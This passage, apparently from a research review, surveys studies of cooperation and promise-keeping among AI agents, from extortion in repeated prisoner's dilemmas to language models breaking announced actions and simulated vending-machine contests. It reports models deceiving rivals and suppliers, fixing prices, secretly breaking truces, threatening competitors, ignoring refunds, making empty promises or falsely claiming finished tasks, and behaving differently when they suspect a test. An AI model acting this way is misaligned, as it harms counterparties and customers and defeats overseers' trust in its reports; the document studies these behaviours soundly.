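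Methods of this kind can produce mutual cooperation, but the agent has to know or assume how its partner learns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this assumption becomes inconsistent if the partner is also learning-aware, because each agent then wrongly models the other as a simple learner. Later methods dropped the explicit model of the partner's learning rule and had a slow "meta-learner" observe a fast, naive learner over many updates. Someone has to assign these roles in advance, which is hard to arrange between agents with different owners.

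### Varied partners, extortion and cooperation

Weis and colleagues, who work at Google, found a way to do without both. They used a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Each payoff is 1 less than the standard one: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Because the number of rounds is fixed, backward induction would in theory rule out cooperation, but they judged 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to play as if the game had no end.

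The learning agents are *sequence models*, networks that read the whole record of the current game before each move. Each plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a "tabular" partner, which never learns. A tabular partner has one fixed probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The researchers drew these five probabilities at random. A learning agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

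The team tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next observations, rewards and actions, including the agent's own. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and slightly favours the action with the better simulated results. The team first trained the network on 200,000 games between random tabular partners, then retrained it in 30 phases, each with 20,000 new games.

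With either method, the agents in the mixed pool converged to cooperation with one another. Two changes to the set-up each turned this into mutual defection:

- **No tabular partners.** Each learning agent trained only against another learning agent.
- **Labelled partners.** At the start of each game, the agent received the five probabilities of a tabular partner, or a marker that the partner was a learning agent.

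More information about the partner destroyed cooperation. The researchers' explanation is that an agent without labels has to work out during the game whom it is facing and adjust, and that this habit of adjusting eventually makes it cooperate. They tested this explanation in stages.

1. They trained an agent only against tabular partners. It learned to find the best response to each particular partner within a single game. The network's parameters do not change during a game, so this adjustment, called *in-context learning*, comes entirely from reading the record.
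2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to *extort* it, using its tendency to adjust to push it into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within each game, each one's pressure made the other cooperate more. Training then reinforced this from game to game, until they cooperated.

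A simple rule shows how extortion works. Under the standard payoffs, suppose an extorter cooperates four times in five after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. In the long run, a partner that always defects gets 1 point a round and one that always cooperates gets 1.6, so a partner that adjusts will learn to cooperate. The extorter then gets 2.2, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. Two copies of this fixed rule would end up defecting against each other, because each sometimes defects after the other cooperates and neither cooperates after the other defects. Extortion can lead to cooperation only because the agents in the experiment also adjust to each other.

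This worked without promises or verification. But an agent that adjusts to its partner can also be exploited by a partner trained to do so. In the second stage, the new A2C agent scored about 1.25 points a round against the frozen one, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. If an owner releases a fixed agent of this kind, everyone else can train against it. The third stage was also less reliable with A2C. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

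Weis and colleagues suggest that the same pressures could arise among foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, because these also learn in context and train on varied material. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from small networks in one game with two actions. Companies that deploy agents will often want to know whose agent is on the other side, and in this experiment that kind of knowledge led to defection. However, the label for a learning agent gave no information about how it would act. A label that accurately identified a partner's commitment might have different effects.

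### Believing that the partner will choose alike

An agent that cares only about its own score can also cooperate, even in a single round, if it treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. An ordinary "decoupled" agent treats its choice as separate from the world it is predicting. An "embedded" agent treats the choice as part of that world, and so as evidence about others who may think as it does. If it believes that its partner is an exact copy, then "I cooperate" implies "my partner cooperates". Evidential decision theory reasons this way, recommending the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes, and recommends defection even against a copy.

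The paper defines a *subjective embedded equilibrium* as one where each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its choice reveals, and those beliefs match what happens when all the agents follow their policies. In the one-round dilemma, suppose each agent thinks that both will cooperate with probability $1-\epsilon$ and both will defect with probability $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero. However small $\epsilon$ becomes, each agent still believes that if it defects, its partner will too. Each agent therefore expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate, and nothing that happens contradicts their beliefs. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, where each agent takes the other's action as fixed.

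The link between the two choices need not be perfect. Under the standard payoffs, a partner's cooperation adds 2 points to an agent's score and its own cooperation takes 1 away, so cooperating is better in expectation when

$$2\,[P(\text{partner cooperates} \mid \text{I cooperate}) - P(\text{partner cooperates} \mid \text{I defect})] > 1.$$

In other words, the agent's own cooperation must raise its estimate of the partner's cooperation by more than half.

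Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated example in which agents count only the current round's points. Each agent starts with a belief $\alpha$ that its partner is an identical copy, and otherwise assumes that the partner's policy was drawn independently from a large set. Two identical agents make the same move every round. Both defect at first, and each takes the matching moves as growing evidence that its partner is a copy. They switch to cooperation once they are more than 50 per cent sure of this, which happens when $\alpha > m_k/(1+m_k)$, where $m_k$ is the prior probability that a policy from the set would have defected in all $k$ rounds so far against a defecting partner. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, they switch when $m_k$ falls below 0.25. If 10 per cent of the prior weight lies on policies that would defect for ever, $m_k$ never falls below 0.1, so an agent with $\alpha$ at 0.05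 always defects. The same evidence can therefore lead to lasting cooperation or lasting defection, depending on an agent's initial belief. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high $\alpha$ because two identical agents are simpler to describe, taking about half as much information as two different ones.

The second condition is weaker than it looks, because it tests beliefs only against what happens. An agent that always cooperates never sees how its partner would have responded to defection. Meulemans and colleagues prove that outside simple repeated games, when agents must also learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies can be part of a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent believes that doing anything else would be disastrous. They also show that a decoupled agent can reach the same cooperation by falsely believing that its own move causes its partner to copy it. An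 observer who sees two agents cooperating can't tell which belief led them to cooperate, or whether it is true.

Agents that predict themselves can also come to cooperate without a belief in similarity. Weis and colleagues based their predictive method on this theory and prove that if its predictions become perfect, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. But their A2C agents, which don't plan with a model of themselves, also learned to cooperate.

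The belief is best justified when the partner runs the same program on the same input with no randomness. The justification weakens quickly when these conditions don't hold. For example, a copy of the same model acting for the other side of a deal has different instructions. A shared developer is poor evidence for the belief, because cooperation rates differed widely between successive small models from OpenAI and from Google in Affonso's games.

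A partner can also exploit the belief that it is a copy. In the repeated example, an agent that always defects looks like a copy until the believer switches to cooperation. In that round the exploiter gets 3 and the believer gets 0. The mismatch proves that the two are not identical, so the believer goes back to defecting for good. Compared with defecting throughout, the believer has lost 1 point and the exploiter has gained 2. A patient exploiter would do better to keep cooperating for 2 points a round, so the believer has some protection while the game continues. It has none in a single round or in the last one, and an exploiter that can change its name may do the same to every new partner. Telling the believer "I am a copy of you" is cheap talk, because an exploiter has as much reason to say so as a real copy.

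## Language models that announce an action and then choose another

Unlike the networks that Weis and colleagues trained, language models can announce an action to each other before taking it. Companies whose agents bargain with other companies' agents may be tempted to rely on these announcements. Two linked experiments from 2026 measured how often models announce one action and then take another.

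### Announcements written by the experimenters

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used six games, each with a single round and three to five players:

- **Diner's Dilemma:** the players split a restaurant bill equally. Each orders either a dish worth 10 that costs 8 or a dish worth 5 that costs 2.
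- **Public Goods:** each player puts up to five tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- **Fishing:** each player catches up to five fish. If the total exceeds three per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.
- **El Farol Bar:** going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and −5 otherwise. Staying at home pays 0.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, each player loses 5.
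- **Weakest Link:** each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own.

Only one player in each game was a model. Its prompt gave the rules, an action it had supposedly announced, and the announcements of the other players, who were fictional. The model then chose its real action in private. The researchers tested every combination of announcements, asked each model five times per case, and took its most frequent answer as the result.

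The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by who would gain if all the other players kept to their announcements. Each rate below is a share of only the cases where that kind of deviation was possible, so the rates don't add up to 100 per cent.

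| Kind of deviation | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-win | Gains | No harm | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Harm | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Benefit | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No benefit | 19.3% |

Breaking an announcement can leave everyone better off. Suppose a model and two others fish in a lake that can survive a total catch of nine. The model has announced two fish and the others four each, which makes ten. If all three do as they announced, they get nothing. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives, the model gets one and the others get four each.

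The selfish deviations come mostly from Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where the selfish action is dominant and leaves the other players worse off. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took every selfish opportunity in those two games, while Qwen3-30B took none in Public Goods. Some of the sabotaging deviations may have been gambles that another player would switch to volunteering. A model that announces it will volunteer and then doesn't loses 5 if nobody else volunteers.

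### What the deviation rate measures

Much of the 56.6 per cent comes from the way the researchers built the cases. They combined every announcement the model could have made with every relevant set of announcements by the others. A model that ignored its own announcement would therefore match it only by chance, in half the cases in games with two actions and a sixth of the cases in games with six. There are three games of each type, so such a model would deviate in two thirds of cases on average. GPT-5-mini deviated at that rate, 66.7 per cent, at every group size. The average for all nine models is lower, which suggests that the announcement made them somewhat more likely to take the announced action.

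Whether these deviations were violations depends on which of the three standards of compliance one applies. The prompt said "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", so a deviation that raised the payout met the agent's own objective. The deviation did contradict an announced commitment, but the experimenters had written the announcement and nobody was relying on it. It broke no outside rule, since the games did not require players to keep their word. The experiment shows that an instruction to maximise payouts often outweighs an announcement in the same prompt. It provides little evidence about lying in the ordinary sense, which requires an intention to mislead when speaking, because none of these models had chosen what to announce.

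Shi and colleagues argue that models which deviate even from announcements assigned to them would probably also deviate from announcements they chose themselves. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a person may feel less bound by words that someone else wrote for them.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasons given for 20,428 deviations. About half of these explanations did not mention the announcement, and 30 per cent noted the change in neutral words such as "reconsidering". In 16 per cent, the deviating model spoke openly of a broken promise or reasoned strategically about the announcement. GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83 per cent of its explanations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left it out of 26 per cent. In one case Claude announced that it would catch no fish, then caught five, explaining that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in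 the rules".

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of this promise-breaking looks like unreflective payoff-seeking rather than deliberate deception. The evidence for this is thin because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and some developers filter the reasoning their models show. Even so, a monitor that searches a model's explanations for talk of lying would miss most of these deviations.

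### Plan, announce, act

In a second experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent privately wrote down the action it intended to take, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
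2. The agents announced their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.
4. Each agent saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and scored the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Its scores went into its own prompt for the next round.

The private plan shows whether a deviation was planned or impulsive. A deviation was planned if the agent had written down a different action from the one it then announced, and impulsive if the agent announced the action it had planned but switched afterwards. Across the groups that used a single model, about four fifths of the deviations were planned.

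The main exception was GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5 per cent of switches were planned. An agent that has just heard two others volunteer has a good reason to change its mind, so the rest may have been reactions to those announcements. The plans are also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The prompt asked for the intended action and the announcement separately and told the agents to maximise their payout, which may have encouraged them to plan to announce one action and take another.

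How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link and 61.9 per cent in Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 ranged from 15.3 per cent in Weakest Link to 96.7 per cent in Diner's Dilemma, and Llama from 10 per cent in the fishing game to 98.6 per cent in El Farol Bar. This is partly because some promises are easier to keep. In Weakest Link, a player who expects everyone else to choose an effort of 5 does best to choose 5 too. Five Claude agents chose 5 in every round, and each earned the maximum of 5 points.

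Over the ten rounds, Shi and colleagues found four patterns:

- **High throughout:** GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of its announcements in every round of Diner's Dilemma.
- **A quick fall:** in the same game, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6 per cent in the second and between 12 and 28 per cent after that.
- **A gradual fall:** Claude went from 95 to 41 per cent in the fishing game, and Llama from 72 to 10 per cent in Weakest Link.
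- **A rise:** GPT-5.2 went from 10 per cent to more than 30 in Volunteer's Dilemma.

### Honest defectors and dishonest cooperators

Agents that became more honest did not always cooperate more. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both began by breaking nearly all their announcements and ended by keeping more than nine in ten. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 over the ten rounds, so its agents were cooperating more. GPT-5.2's agents had mostly stopped promising to contribute, and their payoff ended at 5.03, almost exactly what each player gets when nobody contributes.

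The gap between honesty and cooperation is widest in Diner's Dilemma. Each of the five players gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but ordering the expensive dish is the dominant action.

| Five agents of one model | Announcements broken | Usual order | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |
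| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap | 2.99 |

GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, the selfish choice, and then ordered the cheap one. The Llama agents broke their word more often than any other group and cooperated the most, but they gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5.

The same behavior wasted possible payoffs in El Farol Bar. Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home, so each earned about 0. Two of the five could have gone in every round and earned 10 each.

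How often an agent breaks its announcements does not show whether it is defecting, in the sense of benefiting itself by making the others worse off. In Diner's Dilemma, for example, someone choosing a partner would do better with a Llama agent than with a Claude agent, even though the Claude agents are more truthful.

### Mixed groups

Shi and colleagues then put different models in the same group. These are the payoffs in Diner's Dilemma when one agent of one model announced first and four agents of another model followed:

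| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT-5.2, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| One Claude, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The researchers attribute the gaps to differences in how the models treat announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as binding, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish whatever anyone says, so Llama pays a share of their meals. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten, even though the agents could see who had broken their word. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, did not help Llama, and its payoff among GPT-5.2 agents fell to 0.23.

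This explanation fits the groups with four GPT-5.2 agents, who broke 79 per cent of their announcements. It fits less well elsewhere. The four Claude agents playing with one Llama broke only 14 per cent of theirs, usually saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering it. The payoffs imply that Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds, so misplaced trust can't be the main reason for its losses there. Llama agents playing together didn't treat one another's announcements as binding either, since all of them announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Perhaps Llama ordered the cheap dish in the mixed groups out of the same habit.

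The number of agents also mattered. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the result reversed, which neither explanation predicts. The Llama agents earned 4.38 each, and the GPT-5.2 agents earned 1.53 each.

Whatever the cause, these payoffs could not have been predicted from how each model behaves with copies of itself. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination of models before deploying it. They also warn against using their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems, because they tested only three models in six simple games.

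### When messages help

Non-binding messages can still change what models do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) play four repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When each model could send one sentence before every round, the models switched actions between rounds 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent without messages. The share of rounds in which both models chose the mutually beneficial action rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

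Promise-breaking can also be rare among agents told to maximise their own payoff. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma played by Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The game reversed one action in ten at random, so an apparent defection could be an accident. Agents told only to maximise their own payoff broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, compared with 84 per cent for agents told to deceive.

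Messages also helped the payoff-maximising agents return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. They did so 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without. Results from one small model in one game cannot overturn those from larger models, but they show that an instruction to maximise payoffs need not lead to broken promises when the game is repeated.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured how much a message revealed about the sender's next action. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely actions. Messages from the payoff-maximising agents carried 0.49 bits, and those from the deceptive agents carried 0.02 bits, because the deceptive agents promised cooperation whatever they went on to do. An agent that reliably does the opposite of what it announces is much easier to deal with, because a partner who knows its habit can predict its actions.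 In El Farol Bar, such a partner could have predicted Llama's action correctly 98.6 per cent of the time.

### Promises an agent is unable to keep

Some promises fail because the agent never had the means to keep them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an *empty* promise as one that nothing in the agent's tools or operating conditions can carry out. The agent may lack the tool, or it may not be running at the right time, as when a chatbot says "I will remind you tomorrow" but will not run again until the user writes. The action may also be up to someone the agent can't direct, as when it promises that a colleague will call. Whether a promise is empty does not depend on the agent's incentives, and anyone who knows how the agent is set up can tell that the promise is empty as soon as the agent makes it.

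Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder to pay the rent. They tested models on these requests in five set-ups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock, and basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. With no tools and no information about their operating conditions, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2 per cent and falsely claimed to have already done the task in 8.7 per cent. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent. Its rate was lower mostly because it said what it could not do.

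GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every model, including itself. People who checked a sample of its verdicts found that it had sometimes counted an honest refusal or a clarifying question as a failure. Even if every such disputed case is dropped, the rate for the open-weight models is at least 31.5 per cent.

The researchers tested three remedies:

- **Stating the facts.** A short paragraph told the model when it runs and what it can remember. Without tools, failures fell from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent. With a scheduler, the paragraph made no difference.
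- **Giving instructions.** The prompt told the model never to promise a later action without making the tool call for it. Failures fell by 40.6 percentage points without tools but only 4.4 with a scheduler, where the models also refused more requests that they could have met.
- **Checking each reply.** An automatic checker flagged faulty replies and the model rewrote them. Failures fell by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, with few extra refusals.

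Rewriting a reply removes the promise but doesn't set the reminder. Even with a scheduler available, the open-weight models failed to call it for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it.

Tang and colleagues studied promises to users, but the same check could apply between agents. If a buyer's agent promises to pay when the goods arrive next week, the seller can check whether that agent will be running then and has access to the money, but only if the buyer shows how the agent is set up.

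## Simulated shopkeepers that agree on prices and undercut each other

In the games that Shi and colleagues used, a model picked one action from a short list, but an agent that runs a business makes thousands of choices. It can write its own agreements and choose when to break them and whether to admit it. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has built a simulation in which agents do this.

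Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version. A model gets $500 and one vending machine, and has a simulated year to make money. It finds wholesalers on the internet, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The prompt gives the objective as "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance".

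Vending-Bench Arena places several models' vending machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Suppose two agents each sell 20 cans a day at $2.00, and each can costs them $1.00, so each agent earns $20 a day. If one cuts its price to $1.99 and takes ten of the other's customers, it earns $29.70 and the other earns $10. If they then keep undercutting each other until both charge $1.60, each earns $12. Both would earn more by agreeing to charge $2.00, but either could earn still more by breaking the agreement, at least until the other noticed.

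### The July 2026 games

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran six arena games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs, according to a summary on the Japanese site TechFeed, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. An agent could therefore learn how a rival had behaved so far that year, but could not look up how the model behind it had behaved in other games. It also could not read the rival's private notes and reasoning, where any plan to break a truce would be.

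Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Antipov's *Заработал больше всех — и тут же начал угрожать конкурентам* (2026), Claude Opus 5 at first turned down a price agreement, saying it would violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later itself proposed holding prices at a common level. When Sol refused and said that Claude should be excluded for illegal conduct, Opus 5 made threats and offered payments.

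Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, describes an offer by Opus 5 to divide the market by product line. Opus 5 reasoned that this would not be anticompetitive because nobody would be fixing a price, but American courts treat dividing a market between competitors as seriously as fixing prices. Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they kept to agreed retail prices. This conditional commitment is stronger than a bare promise because it rewards rivals for complying, provided the wholesaler can see what they charge.

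Opus 5 broke the truces it had worked for. In one game it promised Kimi K3 that their pact would last all year, broke it 12 days later without telling Kimi K3, and confessed a week after that. In another it sent an email whose subject line proposed ending the price war, but according to its own records, it planned to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products. Across the six games, Opus 5 broke eleven truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

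These counts depend partly on how many truces each model made, so they don't measure the share it broke. A model that proposes more truces has more to break, and one that refuses a truce and reports the proposer has none. Opus 5's eleven broken truces could be nearly all the truces it made or a small fraction of them.

Sol repeatedly complained about Opus 5 to "management", an address the simulation provided for reports. Every report got the same automatic reply, quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026): "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." No action followed, so the agents could cite an outside rule but had nobody to enforce it. Opus 5 seems to have concluded that nobody would enforce refunds to customers either. In one game it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty.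 Over all six games it paid $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655.

A real cartel faces part of the same problem. Courts will not enforce an illegal agreement, so the cartel's members can't protect an agreed price with an ordinary contract or a deposit held by a bank. They have to rely on watching each other and threatening a price war.

### What the truces were worth

Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, though several news reports gave that figure as its result in the competition. In the arena it finished second with about $7,000, behind Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200). The table shows both kinds of result, along with those from a later set of games in September.

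| Model | Games | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Every model in the table did worse with competitors next door than it did alone. Opus 5 lost the most, more than a third of its solo balance, despite its price agreements. The three July models ended with a combined total of roughly $17,600, while the three September models, which formed no cartel, ended with about $26,600. This comparison doesn't establish that the cartels were worthless, because the September group included a much stronger shopkeeper, GPT-6 Sol, and Andon Labs did not run the same models with and without the option to collude. Still, one side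 abandoned a truce after 12 days, so that truce can't have raised prices for long.

### The September 2026 games

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four arena games between newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. GPT-6 Sol won three of them. None of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas its predecessor had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

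However, all three deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately invented the number. This excludes honest memory errors, which are common. By that test, Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. It also said the arrangement had lasted for months, when it had lasted about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

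Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler, whose price was $2.55, to match $2.45, and then told another supplier that it was already paying $2.45. It also wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and continued to sell stock it had promised to withdraw.

The invented prices came from solo runs, so pressure from rival machines can't explain them. They could also be checked, since a supplier who hears that a competitor charges $1.00 can ask for the invoice before agreeing to anything. Kimi K3 had no document to ask for when Opus 5 promised a truce, because the promise concerned prices Opus 5 had not yet set.

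Lying may be an easy way to get a discount, but a capable model evidently doesn't need to lie to make a high profit. GPT-6 Astra holds the highest solo average of the models above, $15,515, and Andon Labs found that it never lied. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this earlier Claude model joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and made less money. According to Antipov, Anthropic had removed some training on running a business and guarding against bad actors. Andon Labs thinks the skills that raised earlier models' profits also pushed them towards dishonesty.

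### How much a handful of games can show

Cartels formed in all six of Opus 5's games. If each game counts as an independent trial, the model's true rate of collusion in this setting is unlikely (at the usual 95 per cent level) to be below about 61 per cent. No cartels formed in Opus 5.5's four games, which makes a rate above about 53 per cent unlikely. Opus 5.5 therefore very probably colludes less than Opus 5, though the four games alone would be compatible with it colluding fairly often. Its thirty or so refusals make frequent collusion less plausible, but refusals within one game are hardly independent of each other.

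The opponents changed as well. Opus 5 met GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, while Opus 5.5 met GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, so some of the difference may come from the opponents. The $400 gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in July is very weak evidence of which is the better shopkeeper, because Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 for Opus 5's solo average alone.

The results also don't form a steady trend, and one Claude model's record was more often than not a poor predictor of the next model's behavior. Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier Claude models in May. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 colluded in every game in July, but Opus 5.5 did not collude in any game in September.

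Models may also suspect that the shop isn't real, which could bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks it is playing a game may treat a false promise like a bluff in poker, since no actual rival loses money, and so behave worse than it would in a real shop. A model that suspects a test of its ethics may behave better than usual. Price-fixing is an obvious thing to test for, but an exaggerated quote in the middle of a long negotiation looks like routine business. Opus 5.5 refused to collude but lied to suppliers. One would expect this if it recognised the obvious test, but also if Anthropic had trained it specifically against cartels.

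The prompt also matters. An arena prompt for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a threat to shut down agents that performed poorly, according to the entry *Andon Labs* in an online guide to Anthropic's safety reports. Results under such a threat may not show how an agent would behave if its owner merely asked for a good year. In a newer contest, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models compete for profit with real businesses they devise themselves. This removes the doubt about whether the customers exist, but there have been few so far. One business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177.

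### One broken truce, judged four ways

Take the pact that Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 for the whole year and dropped after 12 days.

Opus 5 was instructed to maximise its balance, and by that standard neither agreeing on prices nor cutting its own was wrong, provided that each step made money. Whether the price cut made money depends on how Kimi K3 responded. A week of extra customers is a gain, but if the discovery of the cut set off a price war for the rest of the year, Opus 5 failed by its own objective as well.

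It broke the promise on the day it cut prices. The week of silence made the breach worse, because Kimi K3 may have kept charging the higher price in the belief that the truce held.

Under competition law, that verdict is reversed, as it was for the two shopkeepers who promised each other to keep prices high. In a real market, Opus 5 would have committed an offence on the first day by making the agreement, and the later price cut would not have undone it.

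Developers' published rules are another standard for judging this conduct. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, which covers a rival shopkeeper. It also asks Claude to be honest with the other party in a negotiation, even though Claude does not represent that party. Opus 5 clearly violated these rules when it sent the email about ending the price war while planning further cuts. Its promise to Kimi K3 is a less clear violation, because Opus 5 may have meant it at the time. The constitution does not oblige Claude to keep an illegal bargain. Opus 5 could have refused to join, as Opus 5.5 later did, or told Kimi K3 that it was leaving.

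OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, frames its rule against lying mainly in terms of the user and gives less guidance on how a model should treat a competitor's agent. But it does forbid the model to take illegal actions in pursuit of a task. By that rule, it was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol to propose a minimum price than to sell below it.

### A market where people handed over the goods

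Agents can also make deals that hold. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met and exchanged the goods.

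These agents were no easier to verify than those in the arena. One invented a move to a new home while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog, and the day out still went ahead. The difference was that the agents had no further choices to make once they had agreed on a price. Anthropic had promised participants that the exchanges would take place, the parties were colleagues who knew each other's names, and a buyer could look at the snowboard before taking it home. A price truce has no final exchange and depends on what each agent does every morning for a year.

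Anthropic also notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. All the agents were Claude models, and their owners had reasons to be pleasant to one another. One participant asked his agent to be nice because he would be dealing with coworkers.

The bargains were unequal even though delivery was reliable. Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in parallel, without carrying out the deals, and in two of them it gave some people the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. Someone with a weak agent could inspect the goods, receive what the agent had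 agreed to, and still not notice that a better agent would have got a better price.

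## Pricing algorithms: a legal test that asks for best responses

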